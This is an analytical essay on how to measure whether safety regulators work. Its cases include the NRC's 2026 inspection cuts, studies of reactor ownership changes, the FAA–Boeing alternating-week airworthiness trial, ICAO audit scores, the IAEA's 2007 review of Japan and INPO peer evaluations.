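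Findings are a particularly poor guide to safety because they depend on how hard inspectors look. Green findings fell to their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again from 2021 to 2024 as inspections recovered. The NRC separates findings that its inspectors identify from self-revealing ones, which come to light when something goes wrong, such as oil leaking onto the floor beside a generator. After 2020, inspector-identified findings rose much more than self-revealing ones, as one would expect if the plants had changed less than the inspections. The 2026 cut should therefore reduce findings even if safety stays the same or gets slightly worse, and officials could then cite the lower count to justify further cuts.

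Counting findings per hour can also understate an inspection's value. Companies may prepare well for emergencies partly because they know that inspectors will watch their drills. Inspections of those drills would then find very little, and by Groom's reasoning they would be the ones to cut.

### The break in the record

In May 2026 the NRC also changed what counts as a finding. Inspectors used to ask, among other things, whether a problem had the "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern". A finding now generally requires an actual effect, such as a shutdown or equipment out of service. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a fault in a safety system that could still do its job without repairs or fresh analysis, which is now considered minor. Companies must still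 correct minor violations, but inspectors don't routinely document them, and the NRC expects fewer green findings as a result.

The NRC has also changed how it uses the more serious grades. In August the NRC (2026) stopped grading findings above green for a weakened ability to measure radiation doses. It had already changed the rules for the five categories early in the year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. White findings no longer affect a reactor's category if the company identified the problem itself, and several white results together no longer move a reactor from the second category to the third.

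The 2025 result of 90 reactors out of 95 is therefore not directly comparable with later years, and a fall in findings after May 2026 would not show that plants had become safer. The NRC could make the two periods partly comparable by having inspectors grade a sample of problems under both the old and the new rules for a year or two. Part of that sample could come from the new inspection reports, which will list some notable minor problems.

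### Measures that don't depend on inspectors

Unplanned shutdowns are the clearest example of a measure that is largely independent of inspection effort, because a reactor stops whether or not an inspector is present. Losses of grid power, workers' recorded radiation doses and the failure rates of generators in routine tests are also largely independent of it. So are self-revealing findings, provided the threshold for recording them stays the same. Precursors depend partly on inspection effort, since about half come from inspection findings.

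These measures still depend on honest reporting by the companies. The NRC is abolishing its separate procedure for checking their performance indicators and moving the essential checks into other inspections because, according to King, the procedure had seldom found an error large enough to change a reactor's category. The staff had planned to develop better indicators first and then reduce inspection where the indicators measured the same things. They dropped that plan after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to enough plant data. Crowell called this a missed opportunity.

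Independent measures also miss some of what inspectors look for. A design error in an emergency pump may not cause a shutdown or a failed test for years. If such errors accumulated because there were fewer engineering inspections, the plant could become more dangerous without having more shutdowns.

### How the NRC could have tested the cut

In 2026, the NRC could have reduced inspections at half of its 54 sites, chosen at random, and at the rest three years later. Anything that affected the whole fleet, such as new rules or electricity prices, would have affected both halves. The NRC was also reorganising and losing experienced staff, and the White House had begun to review the NRC's safety rules, so comparing the whole fleet before and after 2026 can't separate the effect of fewer inspections from the effects of these changes.

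Choosing the sites at random would have been essential. According to Power Magazine, the industry asked in 2019 for a cut of 20%, and of at least 25% at better-performing plants. That may be sensible policy, but the better plants would probably have had fewer problems anyway, so comparing them with other plants would make the cut look safer than it was.

Precursors would have been too rare to be the main measure. At the recent average of 7.4 a year, each half of the fleet would have about 11 in three years, and the rate in the half with reduced inspection would have to be about two and a half times the rate in the other half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shutdowns would be a more sensitive measure. With an illustrative 50 shutdowns a year across the fleet, three years would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 50%.

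The best measure would have been a final inspection of a sample of sites from both halves. Inspectors from all four regions would spend the same number of hours at each site and apply the same threshold, without being told which sites had been inspected less. Any difference in the number of hidden faults would then reflect the plants rather than the inspection effort. However, a company with sites in both halves might run them all to the stricter standard, which would hide some of the effect.

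The commissioners chose to change every plant at once and evaluate the results later. They suspended a review of the existing engineering inspections that was due after January 2027, and ordered a review of the new inspections 24 months after those begin. If the NRC spreads the new inspections evenly over three years, about a third of sites will not have had one by the time of that review. King's staff also plan to assess the whole programme by December 2028.

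Crowell had asked the staff to specify by the end of 2026 which results would count as evidence of harm. The commissioners' decision does not include that request. They wrote only that the NRC could readjust the programme after "a significant decline in safety performance", without specifying how large the decline must be or how to measure it. The NRC could still set such criteria before the first results arrive. It could also randomly choose which sites get the new engineering inspection first and compare them with the sites still waiting.

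## Comparisons among plants and aircraft under one regulator

The NRC cut inspections at every site at once, leaving no unaffected plants for comparison. Other changes have reached only part of an industry, which has let economists estimate the effects of some of them.

The best-studied example in American nuclear power is a change of ownership. Until the late 1990s, all the reactors belonged to regulated utilities, which had local monopolies and charged prices that the state set to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and the utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies (Davis and Wolfram 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the reactors better. The NRC regulated both the reactors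 that were sold and those that the utilities kept, before and after the sales.

### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose that 50 reactors change owner and another 50 do not. In this invented example, the figures are unplanned shutdowns per reactor-year:

| Reactors | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Not sold | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

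Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the unsold reactors from the change at the sold ones. Shutdowns per reactor-year fell by 0.5 at the sold reactors and by 0.3 at the unsold ones, which gives −0.5 − (−0.3) = −0.2. Comparing the two groups only after the sales would show no difference, because the sold reactors started out worse. Crediting the new owners with the full drop of 0.5 would ignore the improvement across the whole fleet.

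This is the effect of the sales only if the sold reactors would otherwise have improved as much as the rest, an assumption economists call parallel trends. They can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the sales, but not whether they would have continued to do so without them.

The estimated effect of the sales also depends on whether "as much" means the same number of shutdowns or the same percentage. The unsold reactors improved by 0.3 shutdowns, which was 30% of their starting rate. A 30% improvement would have brought the sold reactors to 0.84 shutdowns, which reduces the estimated effect from −0.2 to −0.14.

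### Reactors sold to independent companies

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, applied this method to the reactor sales, comparing the sold reactors with those that stayed with price-regulated utilities. The median sale took place in 2001. Hausman accounted for differences in technology and size and for changes that affected the whole fleet.

Hausman's measures of safety included initiating events (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that point to a malfunction), fires, the NRC's stronger enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, and she concluded in the paper that safety improved. In a summary for an LSE blog, Hausman (2014) wrote more cautiously that the sold reactors' record was "if anything, better". The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare, but they held up when she varied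 the analysis.

Hausman cites Davis and Wolfram's estimate that the sales also raised the reactors' output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. More running time means more exposure to some kinds of accident. Suppose a reactor goes from running 80% of the time to running 90%, but still has 0.72 shutdowns per calendar year. Its rate per year of running falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The neighbours would care about the yearly total, which hasn't changed, but the rate per year of running is a better sign of how well the owner runs the plant. Hausman found fewer unsafe events at the sold reactors even though they were running more.

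Running time affects the measures in different ways. A reactor still produces heat and needs cooling after it shuts down, so its risk doesn't fall to zero. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during refuelling and repairs, so shorter outages could lower their doses without making an accident less likely.

Hausman's explanation is that safety problems cost an independent owner more than a regulated utility. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so nearly all the revenue from an extra day's electricity is profit. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.4 million in sales each day it is shut down. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers anyway, so it had less reason to prevent a long shutdown.

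The same incentive could make an owner reluctant to shut down a reactor when it should. Hausman acknowledged that the mechanism relies on a strong regulator able to shut down unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. The result might also not hold at a plant close to permanent closure, where the owner has little future profit to protect. The study is therefore weak support for relaxing the NRC's oversight, even if its estimates are right.

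### Were the sold reactors comparable?

Ten reactors had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. NRC inspectors had found dozens of problems at several of the ten. Plants in such trouble usually improve, whoever owns them, because the regulator is watching and the owner has spent a year on repairs. A study that uses their worst years as a baseline can wrongly attribute this recovery to the sale.

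For enforcement actions, this would exaggerate the benefit of new ownership, because penalties would have been unusually high just before the sales. For automatic shutdowns, it could understate the benefit, since a reactor that is already off can't shut down. An evaluator can test for both biases by leaving out the reactors with long outages.

There are also fewer independent cases than the 103 reactors. According to Davis and Wolfram, the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity after the sales. If one big buyer happened to have excellent managers, many reactors would improve together, and treating each reactor as a separate case would overstate the evidence about independent ownership in general. The unsold reactors may have benefited too, since INPO exists partly to spread good practice among companies. In that case, comparing sold and unsold reactors would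 understate the benefit of the sales.

### An estimate that depends on two years

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the effect of the sales on initiating events, which they defined as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they considered errors in method and data, the effect was much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only the years before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, it was not significant in any version of the analysis. Hausman (2019) responded in a two-page *Comment* in the same volume of the journal.

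The effect may not be zero even if it is insignificant without 2008 and 2009, because leaving out two years makes any estimate less precise. Utilities sold 36 reactors between 1999 and 2002 and another 12 between 2004 and 2007, so 2008 and 2009 were the first two full years after all the sales. If new owners needed several years to improve a plant, the benefit would have been clearest then. But those years might also have been unusually good at the sold reactors, or unusually bad at the others, for reasons unrelated to ownership. Data from after 2009 could help decide between these explanations, since a lasting benefit should have continued.

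It isn't surprising that the result was so fragile. From 1999 to 2009, American reactors had 831 automatic shutdowns, or about 0.73 per reactor-year. At that rate, 50 reactors would have about 365 in ten years. With ten years of data before the sales and ten after, for two groups of 50 reactors, the standard error of the estimated effect (on a logarithmic scale) is

√(1/365 + 1/365 + 1/365 + 1/365) ≈ 0.105.

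A fall in shutdowns has to be about 2.8 times this size, or about 25%, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Smaller falls would often be missed. The true threshold is probably higher because shutdowns cluster by plant and by company.

Two careful analyses of the same hundred or so reactors can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a sizeable effect exists. Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns initiating events, so Hausman's results on fires, enforcement and doses need to be assessed separately. Neither paper supports the fear that new owners would make plants much more dangerous, though the claim that they made plants safer is plausible but unproven.

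The same reforms also increased a risk to reactors from the electricity grid. In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai studied grid faults that shut down a reactor or cut off its outside power. Using reports from 104 reactors between 1990 and 2011, Tsai estimated that these events became significantly more likely, especially in summer, when a region set up a competitive wholesale market. Tsai attributed the increase to new ways of running the grid, which now carried more power over longer distances, rather than to equipment failure or human error.

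A loss of grid power is the first step towards a station blackout, so this matters for safety even if each owner ran its plant better than before. It also shows how much the findings depend on what an evaluator means by deregulation. Tsai studied the new markets, and Hausman studied the new owners.

### Plants that faced longer reviews

American reactors under the same regulator differ in ownership, and some also went through much tougher licensing than others. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared how long each reactor had waited for its operating licence with the number of safety incidents its owner later reported. A review that took 1% longer was associated with about 0.4% fewer incidents per month.

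A 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the NRC's predecessor to write its own environmental assessments. Reactors licensed before the ruling had waited an average of 21 months for their operating licences, while those under review at the time waited an average of 46 months. If Benson's relationship held across so large a difference, the longer wait would be associated with about 27% fewer incidents.

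Benson's study comes closer than the reactor sales to measuring the effect of regulation itself. Benson accounted for reactors' technical features and age and for economic and political conditions, but wrote that the data and methods did not provide credible evidence of cause and effect. Regulators may have used the extra time to find faults and make companies fix them. But a reactor that opened later could also have benefited from lessons learned elsewhere, and companies that could afford a long delay may have been better at running plants. The incidents were also minor, so even a causal effect on them would leave the effect on severe accidents uncertain.

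### Separating violations from detection

Comparisons based on inspection findings must also account for differences among inspectors. Feinstein (1989) addressed this in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, using more than 1,000 NRC inspections.

In a simplified version of the model, new violations at a plant follow a Poisson distribution with an average of λ between inspections, and the inspector notices each one with probability p. The recorded number then averages λ × p. An average of three findings could mean an average of ten violations with 30% caught, or four with 75% caught. The findings of one inspector at one plant can't distinguish these two cases.

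When the same inspectors visit several plants, their findings can help separate differences between plants from differences between inspectors. Suppose inspector A averages six findings at one plant and three at another, while inspector B averages four and two at the same plants. Both find twice as many at the first plant, so it probably has twice as many violations. A finds 1.5 times as many as B at each plant, so A probably notices a share of violations 1.5 times as large. These ratios don't show what share either inspector catches, which could be 90% for A and 60% for B, or 30% and 20%.

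Feinstein used models of this kind to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules and to study how detection rates varied among inspectors. The paper also examines how undetected violations relate to abnormal occurrences, because these violations matter to the public mainly if they make such occurrences more likely.

The model also allows violations to persist from one inspection to the next, which has an odd consequence for anyone judging a cut in inspections. Suppose ten new violations arise each year and remain until an inspector finds them. Inspectors catch half of those present. A cut then reduces the share they catch to a quarter:

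| Year | Violations present | Found | Left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| First year after | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Second year | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| Third year | 29 | 7 | 22 |
| Eventually | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Findings halve at first and then climb back to ten a year, because inspectors catch a smaller share of a larger number of violations. By then three times as many violations remain undetected. The companies would find and fix some of these themselves, so a real plant would deteriorate less. Still, if findings returned to their old level some years after the NRC's 2026 cut, the plants could be less safe than before.

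The French data have a similar weakness, because plant managers can differ in how fully they report safety events. *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) compared reactors by age and technology using more than 19,000 events that managers had declared to the regulator between 1997 and 2015. This is roughly 17 a year for each reactor, far more than the number of American precursors.

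Bizet (2017) studied the local commissions that monitor French nuclear plants and found that closer monitoring made managers comply better with the reporting rules but did not affect how carefully they ran the plants. On average, an extra €2,000 in a commission's annual budget led to 1% more reported events. A French reactor with more reported events than another may therefore just have a more active local commission.

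### Boeing and the FAA take turns

The FAA has tried something closer to an experiment. Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, the last stage of production, to confirm that it is safe to operate. The FAA used to let Boeing staff issue these certificates on its behalf, but stopped for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

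On 29 September 2025, Boeing's staff began issuing airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue them in alternating weeks, which would free some FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check whether Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data had produced "comparable production quality findings" in its own weeks and Boeing's. Three days later, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both models.

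Medical researchers call this a crossover design, because the same patients receive each of two treatments in turn. Here the same factories received each kind of oversight in turn, so differences between factories or workforces can't explain a difference in the results. Alternating weekly also spreads the effects of gradual changes across both kinds of oversight. In October 2025, for example, the FAA raised its limit on monthly production of the 737 MAX (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). Faster production could have distorted the comparison if Boeing had issued all the certificates for four months and the FAA for the next four, but with weekly turns it affected both about equally.

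Strict alternation is predictable, however, so a manager could hold back a troublesome aircraft for a week when colleagues would be checking it. Choosing the order at random and announcing it late would have made this harder, but neither FAA announcement mentions random order. Boeing also handled only "some" aircraft, and if these were the simpler ones, similar findings would be less reassuring.

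The effects of one week can also carry over into the next. An airliner takes longer than a week to build, so the same workers and supervisors prepared the aircraft that Boeing checked and those that the FAA checked. If they worked more carefully because an FAA inspector might examine the result, the aircraft Boeing checked benefited too. The FAA's extra surveillance on the production line also covered both groups. The trial therefore can't establish how good the aircraft would be if Boeing issued every certificate, or whether moving inspectors to the production line made them safer.

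### What similar findings mean

The FAA's wording doesn't make clear who made the findings. Funk (2026), in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*, took the announcement to mean that Boeing's and the government's inspectors each reported similar results. On that reading, Feinstein's model applies directly. Alternation should make the average number of faults, λ, about the same in both sets of weeks, so similar findings suggest that the two teams catch a similar share, p. But both teams could be rigorous and catch 90% of the faults, or lax and catch 30%.

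If the FAA's inspectors instead made the findings in both sets of weeks, the result is mainly evidence that the aircraft were of similar quality. That would be reassuring about production but weaker evidence about how well Boeing's staff check aircraft.

The FAA also gave no number of aircraft or findings, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference had to be for the trial to detect it. Suppose ten aircraft a week needed certificates. Eight months would give each side about 17 weeks and 170 aircraft. If the FAA found two minor faults per aircraft, or 340 in all, the trial would have an 80% chance of revealing that Boeing's staff found a fifth fewer. If serious faults turned up on only one aircraft in 20, the FAA would find eight or nine. The trial would then have an 80% chance of revealing a shortfall only if Boeing's staff missed about nine-tenths of the serious faults that the FAA would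 catch.

A second inspection could have shown whether the first inspectors were rigorous or lax. The FAA could have picked a random sample of aircraft from both sets of weeks and sent another team to examine them, without telling the team who had issued the certificates. If the first inspectors had found 12 faults and the second team found 10, of which 6 were the same, the second team would have caught half of the faults the first inspectors found. Its 10 faults would then be about half the total, which suggests about 20 faults altogether and 4 that both teams missed. This estimate assumes that each fault is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, the true total would be higher. Airlines' repair records from the first months after delivery would provide a further check.

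Even a well-designed trial would have tested Boeing's staff while the company had a strong reason to impress the FAA, which could still withhold the rest of Boeing's authority to issue certificates. The staff might become less diligent after the trial. The FAA could guard against this by continuing to issue certificates itself in a few randomly chosen weeks each year.

The trial was still better evidence than regulators usually collect before changing their oversight, because the FAA tried both arrangements over the same period before choosing one. But it covered only the final check on each aircraft. Boeing's staff also do delegated work on new designs, where a mistake can affect every aircraft of a model and an inspector may not be able to see it in a finished one.

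### Why these studies cannot compare regimes

Difference-in-differences removes whatever two groups have in common. The NRC regulated both the sold and the unsold reactors, so Hausman's estimate excludes any effect that NRC oversight had equally on both. The FAA likewise supervised Boeing in both sets of weeks, and its trial compared two ways of issuing a certificate under that supervision, not American certification with European.

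Rust and Rothwell (1995) treated the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently intensified the NRC's safety regulation, and examined how companies then ran their reactors and how profitable those reactors were. But the change applied to the whole American industry, so there was no unaffected group under the same regulator to compare with. State commissions also began refusing more often to let companies pass operating costs on to customers, which makes it harder to isolate the NRC's effect.

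Comparing reactors across countries makes it hard to isolate the regulator's effect, because their owners, electricity markets and designs differ too. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found large and lasting differences among countries in how reliably reactors produce electricity, with American reactors well ahead of those in other highly developed economies. Reliability isn't the same as safety, and a country's lead in it could be due to its owners or electricity market as easily as to its regulator.

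## Audits and peer reviews of regulators

Experts can also examine a regulator directly by reading its laws, counting its inspectors and checking whether it follows up the faults it finds. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how states oversee aviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams to review nuclear regulators. American nuclear companies also evaluate one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident.

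### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO sets international standards for civil aviation and began its present audit programme in 1999. The method is set out in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024. In those years auditors used a list of 790 questions. Each question belongs to one of eight areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and tests one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. These were the average scores:

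| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| A regulator with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

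A state's effective implementation score is the number of questions it satisfies divided by the number that apply to it. A state that satisfies 450 of 600 applicable questions scores 75%. If the state can't provide enough evidence of compliance, the auditors mark the question as not satisfactory.

At the end of 2024 the average score was 68.67% across 159 states, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. Airworthiness had the highest average of the eight areas, at 82.5%, and accident investigation the lowest, at 56.05%. Many states lack the laws, procedures, money or staff to investigate accidents properly, so their accident records may be poor evidence of why aircraft crash.

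States have made more progress in setting up safety oversight than in carrying it out. Scores for the first five elements in the table, which mostly concern laws, staff and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems rose by 3.7. Passing a law or writing a manual is presumably easier than making an airline correct a fault.

The overall score weights every question equally, so a missing document can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect. ICAO now also calculates separate scores for the last three elements and for the questions that matter most to operational safety. An evaluator should prefer these scores to the overall one.

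The answers to individual questions can be more useful still, because a government can act on them without knowing how closely the overall score tracks accidents. AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007), by William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation, gives results for the first 53 states to go through a broader audit that ICAO introduced in 2005. About half had too few inspectors of flight operations, often because the industry paid better. In 68% of the states, the regulator had no formal programme for checking that airlines followed the rules.

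### Large changes between audits

ICAO compared 89 repeat audits from the past decade with the audits before them. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO considers this evidence that its audits improve oversight.

The evidence is weak. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The average gain of 4.9 points is borderline statistically significant. ICAO also considers earlier results and reported progress when choosing whom to audit, so the 89 cases aren't a random sample.

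In 47 of the 89 cases, the score moved by at least 15 points. Some of these changes may be real. In *From audit to action*, Et'hemaj describes how the Albanian aviation authority he directs responded to a score of 46% in 2022 with a 29-month overhaul. Other changes may come from different auditors or revised questions. ICAO could measure how much auditors differ by having two teams audit the same state independently.

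### Do states with higher scores have fewer accidents?

ICAO has reported several times that audit results correlate with accident rates. According to Voss, its 2007 analysis compared accident rates with regions' shortcomings in licensing, surveillance and resolving problems, and the relationship was "extraordinarily strong". Voss gave no correlation coefficient. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) cites a correlation presented at a conference in 2010, also without giving its strength. The 2013 edition calls ICAO's audit results a leading indicator of safety.

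The 2011 report divides the world into only six regions, so a regional comparison of audit scores and accident rates has very few data points. In 2010 Africa had 16.8 accidents per million departures, more than three times the rate of any other region, and its audit scores were also low. Any correlation across regions would depend heavily on Africa.

The pattern among the other regions is much less clear. North America's average score was 93%, and no other region averaged more than 72%. Yet North America's accident rate, 3.3 per million departures, was the same as Europe's and slightly higher than Asia's. The comparison depends on the measure used, because North America had no fatal accidents that year and Asia had nine.

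*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013), a master's thesis at Purdue University, compared individual states and found lower fatality rates where compliance with ICAO's standards was higher. The relationship was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used a negative binomial regression, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson model does. This suits counts of deaths in air crashes, since many passengers usually die together. They again found a link between fatalities and compliance, and also linked fatalities to national income and population.

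These studies are better evidence than the regional comparisons because they allow for income, and rich countries tend to have both safer airlines and better-funded regulators. But statistical significance doesn't show how large the effect is, and allowing for income doesn't rule out every other explanation. Countries with more effective governments tend to get higher audit scores, a relationship that *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) also examines. Such governments may also build better airports and run better air traffic control. Audit scores could then predict accidents well even if supervising airlines had little effect on accident rates. Barnett's finding that airlines from rich and poor countries had similar safety records on shared routes makes this explanation more plausible.

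ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from 1975–1999 while traffic grew. It attributes the lower actual number to its audits, together with technology and other safety measures. But the comparison assumes that safety would otherwise have stopped improving in 1999, even though it had been improving for decades before the audits began.

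### States near the top

Even if better oversight prevents accidents, the effect would be almost impossible to detect among the highest-scoring states. Suppose, for illustration, that every ten points on the score cut the rate of fatal crashes by a third. States at 90% would then have about an eighth of the crash rate of states at 40%, and the difference between these two groups would be easy to see in accident counts.

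But states at 95% would have only 18% fewer crashes than states at 90%. An evaluator would need about 770 fatal crashes to detect this difference, by the coin-toss formula used earlier to compare two regimes. First World airlines would take more than 600 years to have that many at their 2008–2015 rate.

A five-point gap in scores may not mean anything, since repeat audits often move a score by 15 points or more. The score also covers only a sample of ICAO's standards, according to its *Indicator Catalogue 1.001*. Two regulators could both satisfy nearly every audit question and still differ in how well they challenge a manufacturer's engineers.

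The score is particularly uninformative about type certification. Questions on designing and building aircraft don't apply to states without manufacturers, so the worldwide correlation comes almost entirely from other kinds of oversight.

An auditor can also give credit for a procedure that the regulator doesn't follow. An audit of the FAA before the 2025 collision over the Potomac, for example, would have revealed the missing reviews of helicopter routes only if the auditors had asked for the records of those reviews.

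### Review missions to nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have no equivalent of ICAO's score, but they have tried to agree on what a good regulator is. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Effectiveness* in 2001. The report distinguished effectiveness, which is doing the right work, from efficiency, which is doing that work well. An effective regulator ensures that operators maintain an acceptable level of safety and acts before safety deteriorates. It must also be competent, timely and trusted by the public.

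This definition combines a result, plant safety, with descriptions of how the regulator works. Reviewers can observe how the regulator works far more easily than they can measure its effect on plant safety. The agency's 2014 booklet, *The Characteristics of an Effective Nuclear Regulator*, concentrates on what they can observe, including independence, technical competence, openness and a willingness to undergo peer review. These qualities are reasonable, but the list comes from regulators' experience rather than a comparison of accident records.

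The IAEA examines many of the same qualities through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service. A government invites a mission, and its regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries then interviews staff, reads documents and watches inspections. The team makes recommendations where the regulator falls short of a standard, suggests improvements and lists good practices for others to copy. A smaller team usually returns some years later to check progress. European Union law requires member states to invite such a review at least every ten years, but governments elsewhere can choose not to.

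After Fukushima, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the IAEA's peer review missions. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2014), IAEA officials said they did not systematically track whether countries carried out the missions' recommendations, so GAO concluded that the IAEA could not fully determine the missions' effect. GAO urged the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to press for such tracking. The State Department partly agreed, and the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

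Tracking recommendations would give evaluators something close to an outcome measure for the reviews. They could calculate, for example, what share of recommendations a country had carried out within five years. They would still have to consider how important each one was, because a regulator could rewrite its manuals quickly and leave a conflict of interest unresolved.

### The 2007 review of Japan

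In 2007, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The IAEA review described in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) lasted six days, from 25 to 30 June, less than four years before the Fukushima accident.

The team praised Japan's comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. It considered NISA effectively independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. It also wanted a clearer division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that produced safety guides.

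Inspection was another concern. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator quoted in the Phys.org article *IAEA* (2016), said the 2007 mission had raised the problem and Japan had never acted on it.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Kurokawa Commission, an inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament, contradicted the reviewers on independence. According to GAO, it found that NISA was not independent of the nuclear industry or of the ministry that promoted it. NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known that a tsunami could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but did not require it to.

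In its own 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA described a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). Operators accepted this assumption and regulators did not challenge it. The IAEA also criticised the unclear division of responsibilities among Japan's regulatory bodies and the rigidity of their inspections.

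The 2007 team noticed two weaknesses but misjudged the most serious one. One likely reason is that a review of laws and procedures can show whether a regulator has the power to act, but not whether it is willing to use that power against a large company. The reviewers could have checked this by picking a few known hazards, such as tsunamis, and asking what NISA had learned about each and what it had made the operators do.

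Better inspections might not have prevented the Fukushima accident, since NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, already knew about the danger. One failure also can't show how often peer reviews miss serious problems. An evaluator could estimate this better by comparing old mission reports from many countries with the findings of later inquiries. Japan was probably not a special case, since the IAEA warned that some of the contributing factors "were not unique to Japan".

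Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a new one in 2012. An IAEA team reviewed the new regulator in January 2016 and found that it had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). The team also asked for better inspections, an issue reviewers had first raised in 2007. After a follow-up mission in 2020, the IAEA reported that Japan had strengthened its inspections.

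### INPO and the "hostages of each other"

INPO evaluates American nuclear companies rather than their regulator, but it is part of the same safety regime. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts borrowed from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators and maintenance crews and compares their work with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the NRC's rules. INPO then gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5.

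The grades are not public, but the companies' chief executives see them at a yearly meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The NRC can read the evaluations but does not publish them.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), using interviews with people in INPO and the industry. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees argued that this shared risk gave well-run companies a reason to pressure badly run ones, and that INPO had transformed how the industry managed safety. It helped that the industry was small and that many of its leaders had served in the Navy's nuclear programme, so they had similar ideas about discipline and training.

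One of Rees's cases shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company changed its leadership. INPO had understood the problem, but it took the regulator's order to make the company act. Rees later argued that industry schemes like this need a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning a government able to enforce the rules.

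Rees explains convincingly how INPO influences companies, but his study can't show how much safer INPO made them. Every nuclear company joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own regulation in the same years. INPO had been operating for more than twenty years when the NRC recorded its latest significant precursor, at Davis-Besse in 2002.

INPO could let researchers test whether its grades predict trouble. They would divide the plants into a better-graded and a worse-graded half and count the later precursors in each. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 would be just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference. NRC inspectors who have read a bad INPO report might inspect that plant more closely and find more precursors, so the researchers should also compare unplanned shutdowns. Grades from ten or more years ago would be enough and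 would embarrass few current managers.

### Expertise and shared interests

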